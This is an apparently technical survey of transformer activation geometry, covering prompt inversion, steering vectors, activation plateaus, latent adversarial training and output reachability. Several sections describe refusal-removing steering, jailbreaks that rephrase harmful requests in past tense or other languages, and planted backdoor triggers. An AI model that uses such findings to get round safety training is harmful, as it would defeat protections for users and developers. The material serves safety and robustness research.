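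If $f$ has many variables and is not zero at some point $p$, then along any straight line through $p$ it is an analytic function of one variable that is not zero everywhere. Each line therefore meets the zero set only at isolated points, and integrating over all directions shows that the zero set has zero volume. The argument fails for $\max(0,x)$, a function common in older networks, which is zero on half of the line without being zero everywhere. This is possible because no Taylor series describes the function around 0.

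Nikolaou and colleagues then construct by hand one choice of weights for which the two prompts' activations differ. If the prompts have different last tokens or different lengths, they switch off all the layers, which leaves the last token's starting vector plus a vector for its position, and they choose these vectors so that the sums differ. If the prompts differ only at earlier tokens, they set up one attention head to copy the differing token to the end. So $h$ is not zero everywhere, and the set of weights at which these two prompts collide has zero volume. The same holds for all prompts up to a given length taken together, because there are only finitely many pairs.

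This construction needs position vectors that the model adds at the start. Many current models, including Llama, encode position only inside attention, where it affects how much each earlier token counts. In such a model, a prompt of one token and a prompt with that token twice would give the same last activation whatever the weights, because any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector. In Llama, the marker that normally opens every input prevents this by making the vectors differ.

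Training preserves the result because a gradient step is also an analytic map and almost never maps a region with positive volume to one with zero volume. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to each layer separately and names common practices that it does not cover, such as clipping gradients, forcing weights back into an allowed range and updating them in low precision. The theorem is therefore an idealisation of the models people use, and the evidence for them comes more from tests. In the largest test, Nikolaou and colleagues took the ten prompts whose activations lay closest together, appended every token of the vocabulary to each, and found no identical activations among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

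### Reading a prompt back from its activations

If every prompt has its own activations, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. Nikolaou and colleagues do this with an algorithm called SipIt, which needs the activations of one layer at every position. The first activation depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one produces a match. It then keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position in turn. A prompt of $T$ tokens takes at most $T|\mathcal{V}|$ trials. For 20 tokens from Llama's vocabulary that is about 2.6 million trials, while trying every prompt of that length would take about $10^{102}$.

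On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, a tenth of them random strings, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took over an hour, whereas SipIt uses gradients to guess which tokens to try first. It also tolerates errors in the activations smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. On Llama 3.1 8B with its weights rounded to 4 bits, it recovered every token after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that anyone who stores a model's activations is therefore storing the user's text. They offer no efficient method for recovering a prompt from its last activation alone.

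### Three kinds of steering vector

Mishra and colleagues define steering as adding the same vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, at every token position:

$$\tilde r_i = F(\tilde r_{<i}, \tilde s_i; \Theta) + \lambda v.$$

Steering a single layer while the text is fixed leaves the layers below unchanged, so $\tilde r_i$ at that layer is the natural activation plus $\lambda v$. The question is whether some prompt $s'$ produces this activation at some position $k$.

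Their first theorem covers random steering vectors. The squared distance between the steered activation and the other prompt's activation is an analytic function of $\Theta$ and $v$ together. At $v=0$ it reduces to $h$, which is not zero everywhere, so the set of pairs $(\Theta, v)$ that produce a match has zero volume. For single-layer steering, the earlier argument about GLP's random noise also applies. A match would require $\lambda v$ to equal one of finitely many differences between a reachable activation and the current one, which has probability zero when $v$ is drawn at random.

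Steering vectors in practice are not random. Researchers usually collect one group of prompts with some property, $\mathcal{D}_+$, and one without it, $\mathcal{D}_-$, and subtract the average activations:

$$v(\Theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_+|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_+} r(x;\Theta) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_-|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal{D}_-} r(y;\Theta).$$

The weights now determine the vector, so adding it could conceivably always lead from one reachable activation to another. This happens when each group has a single prompt: if $\mathcal{D}_+$ contains only $s'$ and $\mathcal{D}_-$ only $s$, then $v = r(s') - r(s)$, and adding it to the last activation of $s$ gives that of $s'$. The second theorem therefore requires at least two prompts in each group. Under that condition and two others, Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which the steered and natural activations differ. The argument about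 zero sets then shows that they differ for almost all weights.

The other two conditions are that some prompts differ in length across the groups, and that within a group no position has the same token in every prompt. Taken literally, the second condition rules out many practical data sets, because chat models receive each prompt wrapped in fixed markers, so all prompts share their first token. Mishra and colleagues nevertheless hold that every practical data set meets both conditions. The published proof doesn't cover this case, but the gap can probably be closed. An average over several different prompts gives each of them only a fraction of its full contribution, and matching a single prompt's activation for all possible weights seems to require the full contribution.

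The third theorem shows that even if an adversary chooses the vector to force a match at one position, the next position almost surely fails to match. Suppose activations were single numbers, the steered prompt had natural activations 2 and 5, and the target prompt had 3 and 4. Adding 1 turns the 2 into a 3, as needed, but turns the 5 into a 6 instead of a 4. This limit comes from using the same vector at every position. A researcher who can choose a new vector for each token can copy another prompt's activations exactly.

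### What happened in three small models

Mishra and colleagues tested instruction-following versions of three models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, each with about 1 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion. They used one steering vector that weakens refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona. For each vector, they ran SipIt on the natural and steered activations from ten prompts.

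SipIt recovered the prompts from the natural activations. For the steered activations, it found no match even for the first token, for any model or prompt. The first activation depends only on the first token, and the team tried the whole vocabulary, so no prompt has the steered activation at its first position. A longer prompt might still have it at a later position, but SipIt does not search for that.

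The team then chose, at each position, the token whose activation came closest to the steered one. In most cases the chosen tokens matched the original prompt exactly, and in the others they differed from it at only a few positions. In Llama, the result hardly changed at high steering strengths. Mishra and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that steered activations remain close to the original ones.

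A weaker conclusion fits the result just as well. Let $r$ be the natural activation and $r_u$ the activation that another token $u$ would give. The steered activation $r + \lambda v$ is closer to $r$ than to $r_u$ whenever

$$\lambda v \cdot (r_u - r) < \tfrac12 \|r_u - r\|^2,$$

that is, whenever the push covers less than half the way towards $r_u$. A vector for refusal has no particular reason to point from one word to another, so the original token can remain the nearest however hard one pushes. For example, if $r=(0,0)$, $r_u=(4,0)$ and the push is $(1,50)$, the steered point is 50.01 from $r$ and 50.09 from $r_u$. It is far from both, but $r$ is still the nearest.

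A second experiment dropped the requirement that the two prompts have the same length. The team put 1 to 64 example exchanges before a test question, all showing the assistant complying with requests. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing, as it does under steering. But its natural activations moved further from the steered ones, when they should have moved closer if examples and steering had the same internal effect. In Qwen, Gemma and a version of Llama with 4-bit weights, the distance grew only slightly.

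Mishra and colleagues infer that examples and steering work through different mechanisms. Total distance is a poor measure for that purpose. If the examples change an activation by $\delta$, its squared distance to the steered activation becomes

$$\|\delta - \lambda v\|^2 = \lambda^2\|v\|^2 - 2\lambda\,\delta\cdot v + \|\delta\|^2.$$

Sixty-four examples change an activation in many ways unrelated to refusal, so the last term is large, and the distance can grow even when the examples also push along $v$. For example, if $\lambda v = (1,0)$ and $\delta = (0.8, 1.5)$, the examples move the activation 80 per cent as far along $v$ as steering does, but the distance rises from 1 to 1.51. Comparing the mechanisms would require measuring the component of $\delta$ along $v$.

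The team also put up to 15 trained vectors, which need not correspond to any token, in front of the prompt, but these failed to reproduce the steered responses. The training may have been inadequate, because such vectors can strongly influence a model's output. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained single input vectors that each made Llama 3.2 1B reproduce a 512-token text with at least 99 per cent accuracy.

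### The vocabulary is the obstacle

Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) prove in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that transformers of the usual design can almost always produce any vector if an attacker can choose the input vectors freely. This doesn't contradict the findings above, because a user can only choose tokens.

Their proof uses the fact that each layer adds an update to a vector $x$ and computes this update from a normalised copy, $N(x)$. Since normalised vectors have limited length, the update $f(N(x))$ can't exceed some size $M$. In one dimension, a number plus a continuous, bounded amount runs from minus infinity to plus infinity and so takes every value on the way. In more dimensions, let $y$ be the target and consider the map

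$$x \mapsto y - f(N(x)).$$

The continuous map $x \mapsto y - f(N(x))$ sends a large enough ball into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it has a fixed point $x^*$. That point satisfies $x^* + f(N(x^*)) = y$, so the layer maps $x^*$ to the target $y$. Repeating this argument backwards through the layers gives input vectors that produce $y$ at the last layer.

Some input vectors would therefore produce the steered activation, but they aren't in the vocabulary table. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorem does not apply directly to typed prompts. Together, the two results place the obstacle in the text rather than the layers, because finite sequences of a few hundred thousand starting vectors can produce only a countable set of states. This argument doesn't depend on the dimension or curvature of the activations. It would hold even if natural activations filled the whole space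 evenly, so it provides no evidence that they lie near a low-dimensional manifold.

### Exact matches and near matches

The theorems rule out only exact equality between a steered activation and one produced by a prompt. Every steered activation could still have a reachable activation very close to it. Similarly, adding $\sqrt2$ to a fraction never gives a fraction, but there are fractions within a billionth of the result.

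If a state counts as reachable only when a prompt reproduces it exactly, a steering vector a billionth of a unit long makes it unreachable, with no noticeable effect. Even rerunning the same prompt can fail to reproduce a state exactly. Mishra and colleagues note that results vary slightly when a computer processes several prompts at once, so most of their tests counted a token as a match if its activation was about ten times closer than that of the next best token.

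The theorems establish little about how far a steered activation is from the nearest one a prompt produces, as a count of prompts shows. There are $128{,}256^{1000}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, or about $2^{16{,}969}$. If their activations were spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions, they would form a grid with $2^{16{,}969/4{,}096} \approx 18$ points along each side, spaced about 0.06 apart. For prompts of 10,000 tokens, the spacing would be about $3\times10^{-13}$. Real activations are not spread like this, and Mishra and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether any come near a particular steered state. The distance that counts as near depends on how strongly later layers respond to small differences.

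### Vectors that a computer can store

Computers round every coordinate, which the theorems ignore. As the count for Llama 3 70B showed, sufficiently long prompts then outnumber the available vectors. For activations with $d$ coordinates of $b$ bits each, prompts of $L$ tokens do so once

$$L > \frac{d\,b}{\log_2 |\mathcal{V}|}.$$

Kuratov and colleagues use the same ratio, bits per vector divided by bits per token, as an upper limit on how many tokens one vector can encode. Llama 3 8B has activations with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the ratio is $65{,}536/16.97 \approx 3{,}862.2$. At any length of 3,863 tokens or more, some prompts must therefore share an activation.

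Prompts may still fail to reach some vectors. Many of the $2^{65{,}536}$ combinations of bits stand for coordinates far larger than any that the model computes, so fewer vectors are available and collisions become unavoidable at shorter prompt lengths. If each coordinate took only 1,024 different values in practice, prompts would outnumber vectors from 2,414 tokens. Counting can't establish whether some long prompt produces a given steered activation after rounding. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't cover rounding. They repeated the inversion test on Llama with 4-bit weights and again found no match for the steered activations, but that test covers only prompts of the same length, which are far too short for the counting argument to apply.

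In tests, rounding the activations themselves produced collisions only when the rounding was severe. In Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found none at full precision or 8 bits, and a small number at 4 bits, mainly in the deeper layers.

Some unusual prompts nearly collide without any such treatment. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once more. They prove that the two final activations get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, provided that the influence of position fades with distance. A simplified case shows why. Suppose attention takes a plain average of one opening marker with value 1 and $n$ copies of a token with value 0. The result is $1/(n+1)$, or $1/(n+2)$ with one more copy. These numbers always differ, which is consistent with the injectivity theorem. But in bfloat16, a 16-bit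 format with only eight significant binary digits, they often round to the same number once $n$ passes a few hundred.

### Two ways to shift one belief

A different line of work treats steering and prompting as interchangeable. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model's behaviour by its belief in a concept $c$, for instance that it should answer as a certain persona. Let $c'$ be the alternative that the concept does not apply. Bayes' rule for a prompt $x$ then gives

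$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}.$$

The first term on the right is the belief before the model sees any examples, and the second is the evidence that the examples supply. Steering, on this account, changes the first term. If a linear probe along a direction $d$ reads off the log odds, then adding $m\,d$ to the activation raises them by $m\|d\|^2$, whatever the prompt. Examples change the second term, with diminishing returns. For $N$ examples and steering strength $m$, the log odds are

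$$a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

with four constants that Bigelow and colleagues fit to the data. The behaviour becomes more likely than not when this sum passes zero, which happens at

$$N^* = \left(-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

For example, with the invented values $a=2$, $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the switch takes 36 examples without steering, 16 at steering strength 1, 4 at strength 2, and 64 at strength −1.

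Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas the model normally rejects, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and the prompts contained up to 128 examples of answers in character. For steering strengths left out of the fit, the formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average answer probabilities. The predicted switching points correlated at 0.97 with the observed ones.

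The fit describes averages over many questions better than individual answers, and it fails at large steering strengths, where more steering no longer strengthens the behaviour. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The group also computed steering vectors from prompts that already contained several examples. When scaled to the same length, these vectors worked less well than vectors from single questions. The group found this counter-intuitive and could not explain it.

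Mishra and colleagues object that steering can reach states that no prompt produces, so there may be no series of examples that reproduces the model's internal state under steering. The objection is correct but doesn't affect the formula, which predicts only the log odds of an answer. If the log odds depend linearly on the activation, then all activations with the same log odds form a flat 4,095-dimensional set within Llama's 4,096-dimensional activation space. Steering and examples can therefore produce activations that are far apart in that set but make the answer equally likely. Bigelow and colleagues fitted answer probabilities, so their results support a shared effect on behaviour more than a shared mechanism. To test for a shared mechanism, one could measure how far each added example moves the activation along the steering vector, which the experiment with compliant examples did not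 include.

### The same behaviour from another state

Most of the detail in a model's activations doesn't affect its output. If the model always picks the token with the highest score, each token corresponds to a whole region of final activations. A prompt can therefore reproduce the effect of a steered state without reproducing the state itself, as long as it brings the final activation into the same region at each step of the text.

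Mishra and colleagues therefore go too far when they write in a caption that "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". Their own experiment is evidence against this, because Llama stopped refusing when given enough compliant examples, even though its activations stayed far from the steered ones. Similarly, Llama adopted the personas in Bigelow and colleagues' study both under steering and from examples alone.

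Their warning against inferring from a successful steering experiment that a model is vulnerable to prompts is still sound. Such an experiment shows that the later layers produce the behaviour from at least one state, not that any prompt leads to a state with the same effect. But the proof doesn't justify the opposite inference either. If a developer can elicit a behaviour only by steering, users may still be able to elicit it by typing, and the developer has to search over prompts and check the outputs to find out.

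## How a model responds to small changes in its activations

A steered activation's distance from natural ones matters only if it affects how later layers process the activation. If it does, the model may run computations that no text would trigger. Researchers test this by changing an activation at one layer by a known amount and measuring the effect in later layers.

### Where a random push goes

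The simplest change is a push in a random direction. On average, only about 0.5 per cent of the push's squared length lies along a 20-dimensional manifold in a 4,096-dimensional space. The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and in a random vector they all have the same average, which must be $1/4{,}096$. The squares of the 20 coordinates along the manifold therefore have an average total of $20/4{,}096$.

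The share of a random vector's squared length that lies along the manifold varies little from one vector to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. A random push of length 1 therefore moves the activation about 0.07 along the manifold and 0.998 away from it. The estimates that give the manifold 20 dimensions are probably too low, but even with 200 dimensions the share would be under 5 per cent.

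We should therefore expect a weak response to random pushes. If the later layers passed on changes along the 20 directions at full strength and ignored all others, the response to a random push would be about 7 per cent of the response to an equally long push along the manifold. But that response would grow in proportion to the push, so this would not explain a response that stays near zero and then jumps.

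### Plateaus in GPT-2

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for such a jump in the predictions of the smallest GPT-2. They took the activation after the first layer at the last token of a ten-token text and rotated it in a random direction. They measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, where the activation has moved by $2\sin 20^\circ \approx 0.68$ times its own length. They call this flat stretch a plateau, and they found none when they started from artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution.

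(The KL divergence exaggerates flatness, because it grows with the square of a small change. The comparison with artificial activations is the better evidence, since it uses the same measure on both sides.)

Heimersheim and Mendel were testing the theory of superposition, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, each along its own direction. The directions can't all be orthogonal, so every active concept adds a little noise to the others, and the layers would have to suppress small deviations to keep this noise from building up. A reader of the post objected that plateaus would also follow from two simpler assumptions, that the model behaves correctly on ordinary text and that it reads information along particular directions. Heimersheim agreed that explanations other than superposition were possible, but still thought the results required some kind of error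 correction.

A second experiment found that pushes towards another real activation changed the output at smaller angles than random pushes did, as one would expect if the network responds mostly to differences that occur in text. But the random directions had involved subtracting the original activation, so Lee and Heimersheim proposed a better baseline later in 2024, in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*. Heimersheim then added a note to the first report that this flaw might explain most of the difference.

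### From one plateau to the next

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024), Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues moved one prompt's activation in a straight line toward another's instead of at random. They replaced the first prompt's activation after the first layer, $A$, with $A + \alpha(B-A)$, where $B$ is the second prompt's activation at the same layer. They did this for 50 values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and measured how far the last layer's activation moved. They used OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

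As the activations moved from those for "The house at the end of the street was very" to those for the same words ending in "in" instead of "very", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For pairs with similar meanings, such as a cloud of "mist" and a cloud of "dust", the output changed at a roughly even rate. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations fall into stable regions, within which the output is nearly constant, and that similar prompts share a region. On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was absent in untrained models, grew sharper during training and was sharper in larger models.

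Almost all points on a line between two natural activations are states that no prompt produces exactly, yet much of the line gives nearly the same output as one of its ends. In those stretches, distance from natural activations has little effect on the next token.

A simple one-dimensional example shows how layers can produce this pattern. Suppose each layer computes

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \tfrac12\,(x_l - x_l^3).$$

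The values 1 and −1 stay where they are, and nearby values move towards them. After three layers, 0.6 and 0.9 become 0.995 and 1.000, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.3 to 0.005. Over the same layers, −0.1 and 0.1 become −0.33 and 0.33, so the gap between them grows from 0.2 to 0.66. Each layer flattens the plateaus a little more and steepens the boundary between them.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, observed this gradual build-up in GPT-2 Large. The more layers they left between the change and the measurement, the flatter the plateaus became. Freezing each layer's attention at its average output made little difference, but doing the same to the feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, removed the plateaus entirely. A version of the model without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so normalisation is not necessary for them.

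### Newer models

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, found plateaus in six newer models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 9B. (Gemma had been an exception in Janiak and colleagues' tests.) They also asked whether some directions break the plateau more easily than others. They found candidate directions by averaging the difference in activations between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", then pushed along two of these directions at once.

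Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the pushes that break the plateau along each direction alone, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ the two components of a mixed push that just breaks it. They fitted the exponent $p$ in

$$\left(\frac{r_1}{R_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{r_2}{R_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If $R_1=R_2$ and $p=2$, only the total length of the push matters. With a larger $p$, a mixed push has to be longer than a pure one, by a factor of $2^{1/2-1/p}$ for an even mixture.

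The median exponent was 2.30 for the concept directions and 2.02 for random ones. It was also 2.02 for the most informative control, differences between randomly paired real activations, which have the same statistics as the concept directions but no shared meaning. The exponent was higher for concept directions in all six models, but the effect is small. At 2.30, an even mixture of two directions needs a push only about 5 per cent longer than either direction alone. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true effect is larger, because their directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network with known concept directions, the exponent was 3 to 3.4, which makes the push 12 to 15 per cent longer.

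They favour error correction for superposition as the explanation for the plateaus, but acknowledge that activations might instead lie near a low-dimensional manifold, with later layers mapping small departures back onto it. Observing plateaus is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, come closer to testing whether activations return to natural states. They compared real activations in Llama, OLMo 3 and Qwen 3 models with artificial ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. Natural activations generally grow longer from layer to layer, but the artificial ones often shrank. At the layer where this difference was clearest in each model, the change in length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.965 to 0.997. Over further layers,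 the growth of the artificial activations approached the natural rate.

The later layers therefore respond to something in natural activations beyond their mean and covariance. The Fréchet distance, which is used to check generated activations, cannot detect such structure. It is less certain that artificial activations gradually return to natural regions. Those that grow at the natural rate may have done so, as Finlayson and colleagues believe, but activations outside those regions could grow at that rate too.

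Another experiment drew a circle through each pair of natural activations and measured how much the next few layers stretched each part of it. The layers stretched the part between the two activations and compressed the parts around them, so each activation had its own basin. Most pairs of artificial activations shared a single basin. The natural activations came from web pages and similar documents, so the experiment doesn't show where activations from an attacker's string of odd tokens would fall.

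In this picture, steering works when it moves an activation from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at the first token of a reply into a "refusal" basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless question. Finlayson and colleagues also steered Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese, choosing the strength for each token so that the activation landed in the middle of the Chinese basin. On web text, the most probable next token was Chinese 58.6 per cent of the time without tuning, 74.8 per cent with a single strength tuned in advance, and 77.9 per cent with the basin method. The best possible choice for each token gave 82.4 per cent. Using basins to set the strength therefore helped, but tuning a single strength had already achieved most of the gain.

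A small change to a model's activations may leave a trace even when it doesn't show in the output. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that models can identify which of several sentences had noise added to its activations. The probability the model assigned to the sentence did not explain this. The paper speculates that models track how far the activations are from where they should be for that layer and token.

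### Harmless and harmful divergence

Researchers often edit a model's activations and treat its response as evidence about how it ordinarily processes information. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examined three common editing methods, including adding the average difference between two groups of activations, and found that all three produced activations measurably different from natural ones. They call these activations divergent and ask when the divergence undermines conclusions about ordinary processing.

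Divergence is harmless to many conclusions if the rest of the network gives the same result with or without it. For example, a layer that uses only the sum of two coordinates gives the same output for $(2,3)$ and $(12,-7)$, even if the second pair is unnatural. Divergence is harmful if it switches on a part of the network that is off for natural activations.

Grant and colleagues construct a small example. An activation has four coordinates, and three units compute

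$$\begin{aligned} z_1 &= 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.5x_4 - 0.5,\\ z_2 &= x_2 - 0.5,\\ z_3 &= x_1 + x_2 - x_3 - x_4. \end{aligned}$$

Each unit outputs its value if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If the outputs add up to more than 0, the network assigns the input to class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and the edit adds this vector to the class-B activations to turn them into class A.

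| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Edited B: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit succeeds both times, but for $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ it works entirely through unit 3, which no natural activation switches on. Anyone who looked only at the sum would conclude that the edit had triggered the normal mechanism for class A.

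As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving each edited activation to the nearest point between natural ones. Here that point is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, the average of the two class-A activations. Its sum is 0, so the edit no longer succeeds, which they take as confirmation that its success depended on the divergence. But both edited activations have the same nearest point, so the safeguard also undoes the edit that worked through unit 1, a normal part of the mechanism. An average of natural activations may not itself be natural, just as an average of points on a circle can lie off the circle, so this safeguard can break a valid edit.

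The harm may also appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the example, a number $v$ from the context counts towards a third class, C. When the edit switches on unit 3, the network chooses C once $v$ exceeds 0.75, while with natural activations $v$ must be at least 1.25. The edit looks fine at $v=0.5$, but at $v=1$ it makes the network choose C, which wouldn't happen with natural activations from either class. A plateau measured on a few prompts can't rule out such an effect on others.

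To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls edited activations towards the average of natural ones with the intended properties. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small penalties brought edited activations closer to natural ones without making the edits less accurate. In an artificial task, methods that produced less divergence also worked better on new classes. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence makes interference from idle pathways less likely but doesn't rule it out.

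### Training against the worst change

Developers can also use unnatural activations on purpose, to make a model safer. In latent adversarial training, an optimiser looks for the small change to the activations that does the most damage, and training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write the objective as

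$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\bigl(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\bigr).$$

Here $f_\theta$ stands for the layers below the change $\delta_i$, and $g_\theta$ for the layers above it. The desired output for the input $x_i$ is $y_i$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives $y_i$ a low probability. The size of $\delta_i$ is at most $\epsilon$.

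A common variant also gives the optimiser a harmful reply to aim for. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives typical settings. The optimiser changes activations at four depths, taking 16 steps in the direction that most increases the likelihood of the harmful reply and reduces that of the harmless one, and keeps the length of the change below 6. Training then adjusts the weights to have the opposite effect, and the cycle repeats for 500 training steps.

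Worst-case changes are far more effective than random ones. For small changes, the loss rises by about $g\cdot\delta$, where $g$ is its gradient. The most damaging change of length $\epsilon$ raises it by $\epsilon\|g\|$, while a random change of the same length typically moves it by only $\epsilon\|g\|/\sqrt d$, up or down. With 4,096 dimensions, the difference is a factor of 64. An activation can therefore sit on a wide plateau, as measured by random pushes, and still be close to a harmful region in one particular direction. (Some methods do train on random changes, among them one in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025).)

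Casper and colleagues train models to withstand edits to their activations. They do not expect attackers to make such edits, but hope the models will also withstand attacks and hidden triggers that their developers never thought of. This training improved an image classifier's robustness to unfamiliar attacks by 68 per cent more than ordinary adversarial training did, measured by the trade-off with normal accuracy. For a text classifier, the advantage was only about 1 per cent. In some configurations, the training made a language model more responsive to a trigger planted earlier.

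### Should the changes stay within reach?

Casper and colleagues point out that real inputs can't produce every activation, and see this as an advantage of searching over activations rather than text. Searching over text is slow and misses failures, whereas an optimiser can move freely through activations and find a harmful computation without knowing which prompt leads to it. A model that withstands this wider set of activations also has a margin of safety, so its developers don't need to know exactly which activations prompts can produce.

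One reason to limit the changes is that every state in the permitted region constrains the weights, even if no prompt leads near it. According to *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026), latent adversarial training needs more than 150,000 examples and can severely reduce a model's usefulness. Unreachable states may be part of the reason, but a simpler possible explanation is that the bound on the changes is too large. If a harmful and a harmless request have activations only 5 units apart and the bound is 6, the optimiser can turn one into the other, and the model is then trained to both refuse and answer from the same state. A smaller bound would resolve this conflict, but excluding unreachable states wouldn't, since harmless requests are reachable.

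It is also unclear how to impose the limit. If the optimiser could use only activations that exactly match those produced by a prompt, it would be back to searching over text. Casper and colleagues use a much looser restriction, which keeps each coordinate between its lowest and highest values in the current batch of natural activations. That still permits very unnatural states. For example, if 4,096 coordinates range from −1 to 1 but typically have a magnitude of 0.3, natural activations are about 19 units long, while the restriction permits activations up to 64 units long.

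*Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026), which is not about language models, penalises the optimiser for moving away from a fitted manifold, and the penalty grows with distance. A generative model of activations could supply a similar penalty for language models. But it would steer the search away from both unreachable states and the rare prompts that attackers look for.

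*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) provides some evidence that most damaging changes to a network's inputs lie in a small set of directions. Removing the subspace spanned by these directions from the attacks cut their success rate from 28 to 9 per cent, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 25. Training only against changes in the subspace took 8.7 times less computation than the standard 40-step method and was equally effective against very small changes, but less effective against larger ones. However, the researchers chose these directions because changes along them do damage, not because natural data vary along them.

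In language models, the more pressing problem seems to be reachable states that the training misses. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, note that adversarially trained models still comply with harmful requests written in the past tense or in another language. Such rewording can move the activation well beyond $\epsilon$ from every training example. The region around the training examples can therefore include many states that no prompt produces, but few of those that simple rewording produces. Hu and colleagues generate likely prompts with a diffusion language model, apply continuous changes to those as well, and report much greater robustness than earlier methods. *MixAT* (2025) likewise found that training on both altered text and continuous changes made models more robust than training on either alone.

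Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, cover more kinds of harmful reply without new prompts. They argue that existing methods keep targeting the same few harmful replies, although real attacks also work through role-play, code or hypothetical scenarios. They optimise several vectors at once, adding each at an early layer and recording the average shift it causes at a later one. They maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix of these shifts. Two shifts of length 1 score $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ if they are parallel and 2 if they are orthogonal, so the objective favours large shifts in different directions. They report more varied harmful replies during training and better resistance to attacks afterwards. However, the objective does not restrict the early activations to states that a prompt can produce.

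## Which outputs a prompt can bring about

Most users care only about the text a model writes, and a prompt may produce the text they want even where it can't reproduce the activations that steering produces. Results on which outputs a prompt can produce seem to conflict. In theory, a user can steer a chatbot to any meaning, and in practice ten well-chosen tokens nearly always produce the desired next word. Yet several small models fail to write a short text at a requested level of formality.

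### Steering a chatbot to a meaning

In May 2023, Soatto and colleagues asked which states a user can bring a chatbot into by choosing prompts. Users had already led a popular chatbot to give replies that many readers found disturbing.

The targets of control are meanings, defined as equivalence classes of complete sentences that some classifier treats as the same. A sensible classifier would put "It is raining" and "Rain is falling" in one class. The classifier has to come from outside the text, in practice from people who label or rank sentences. Two people may classify the same sentence differently, so the reachable meanings depend partly on whose judgement is used.

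Random sampling gives every sentence some chance of appearing, so it is easy to reach a meaning with some small probability. But a 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of $10^{-6}$ has a probability of only $10^{-120}$, so no user would ever see it. Soatto and colleagues therefore also define a stronger notion, almost certain reachability, and argue that a chatbot is controllable in this sense if we consider only meaningful sentences.

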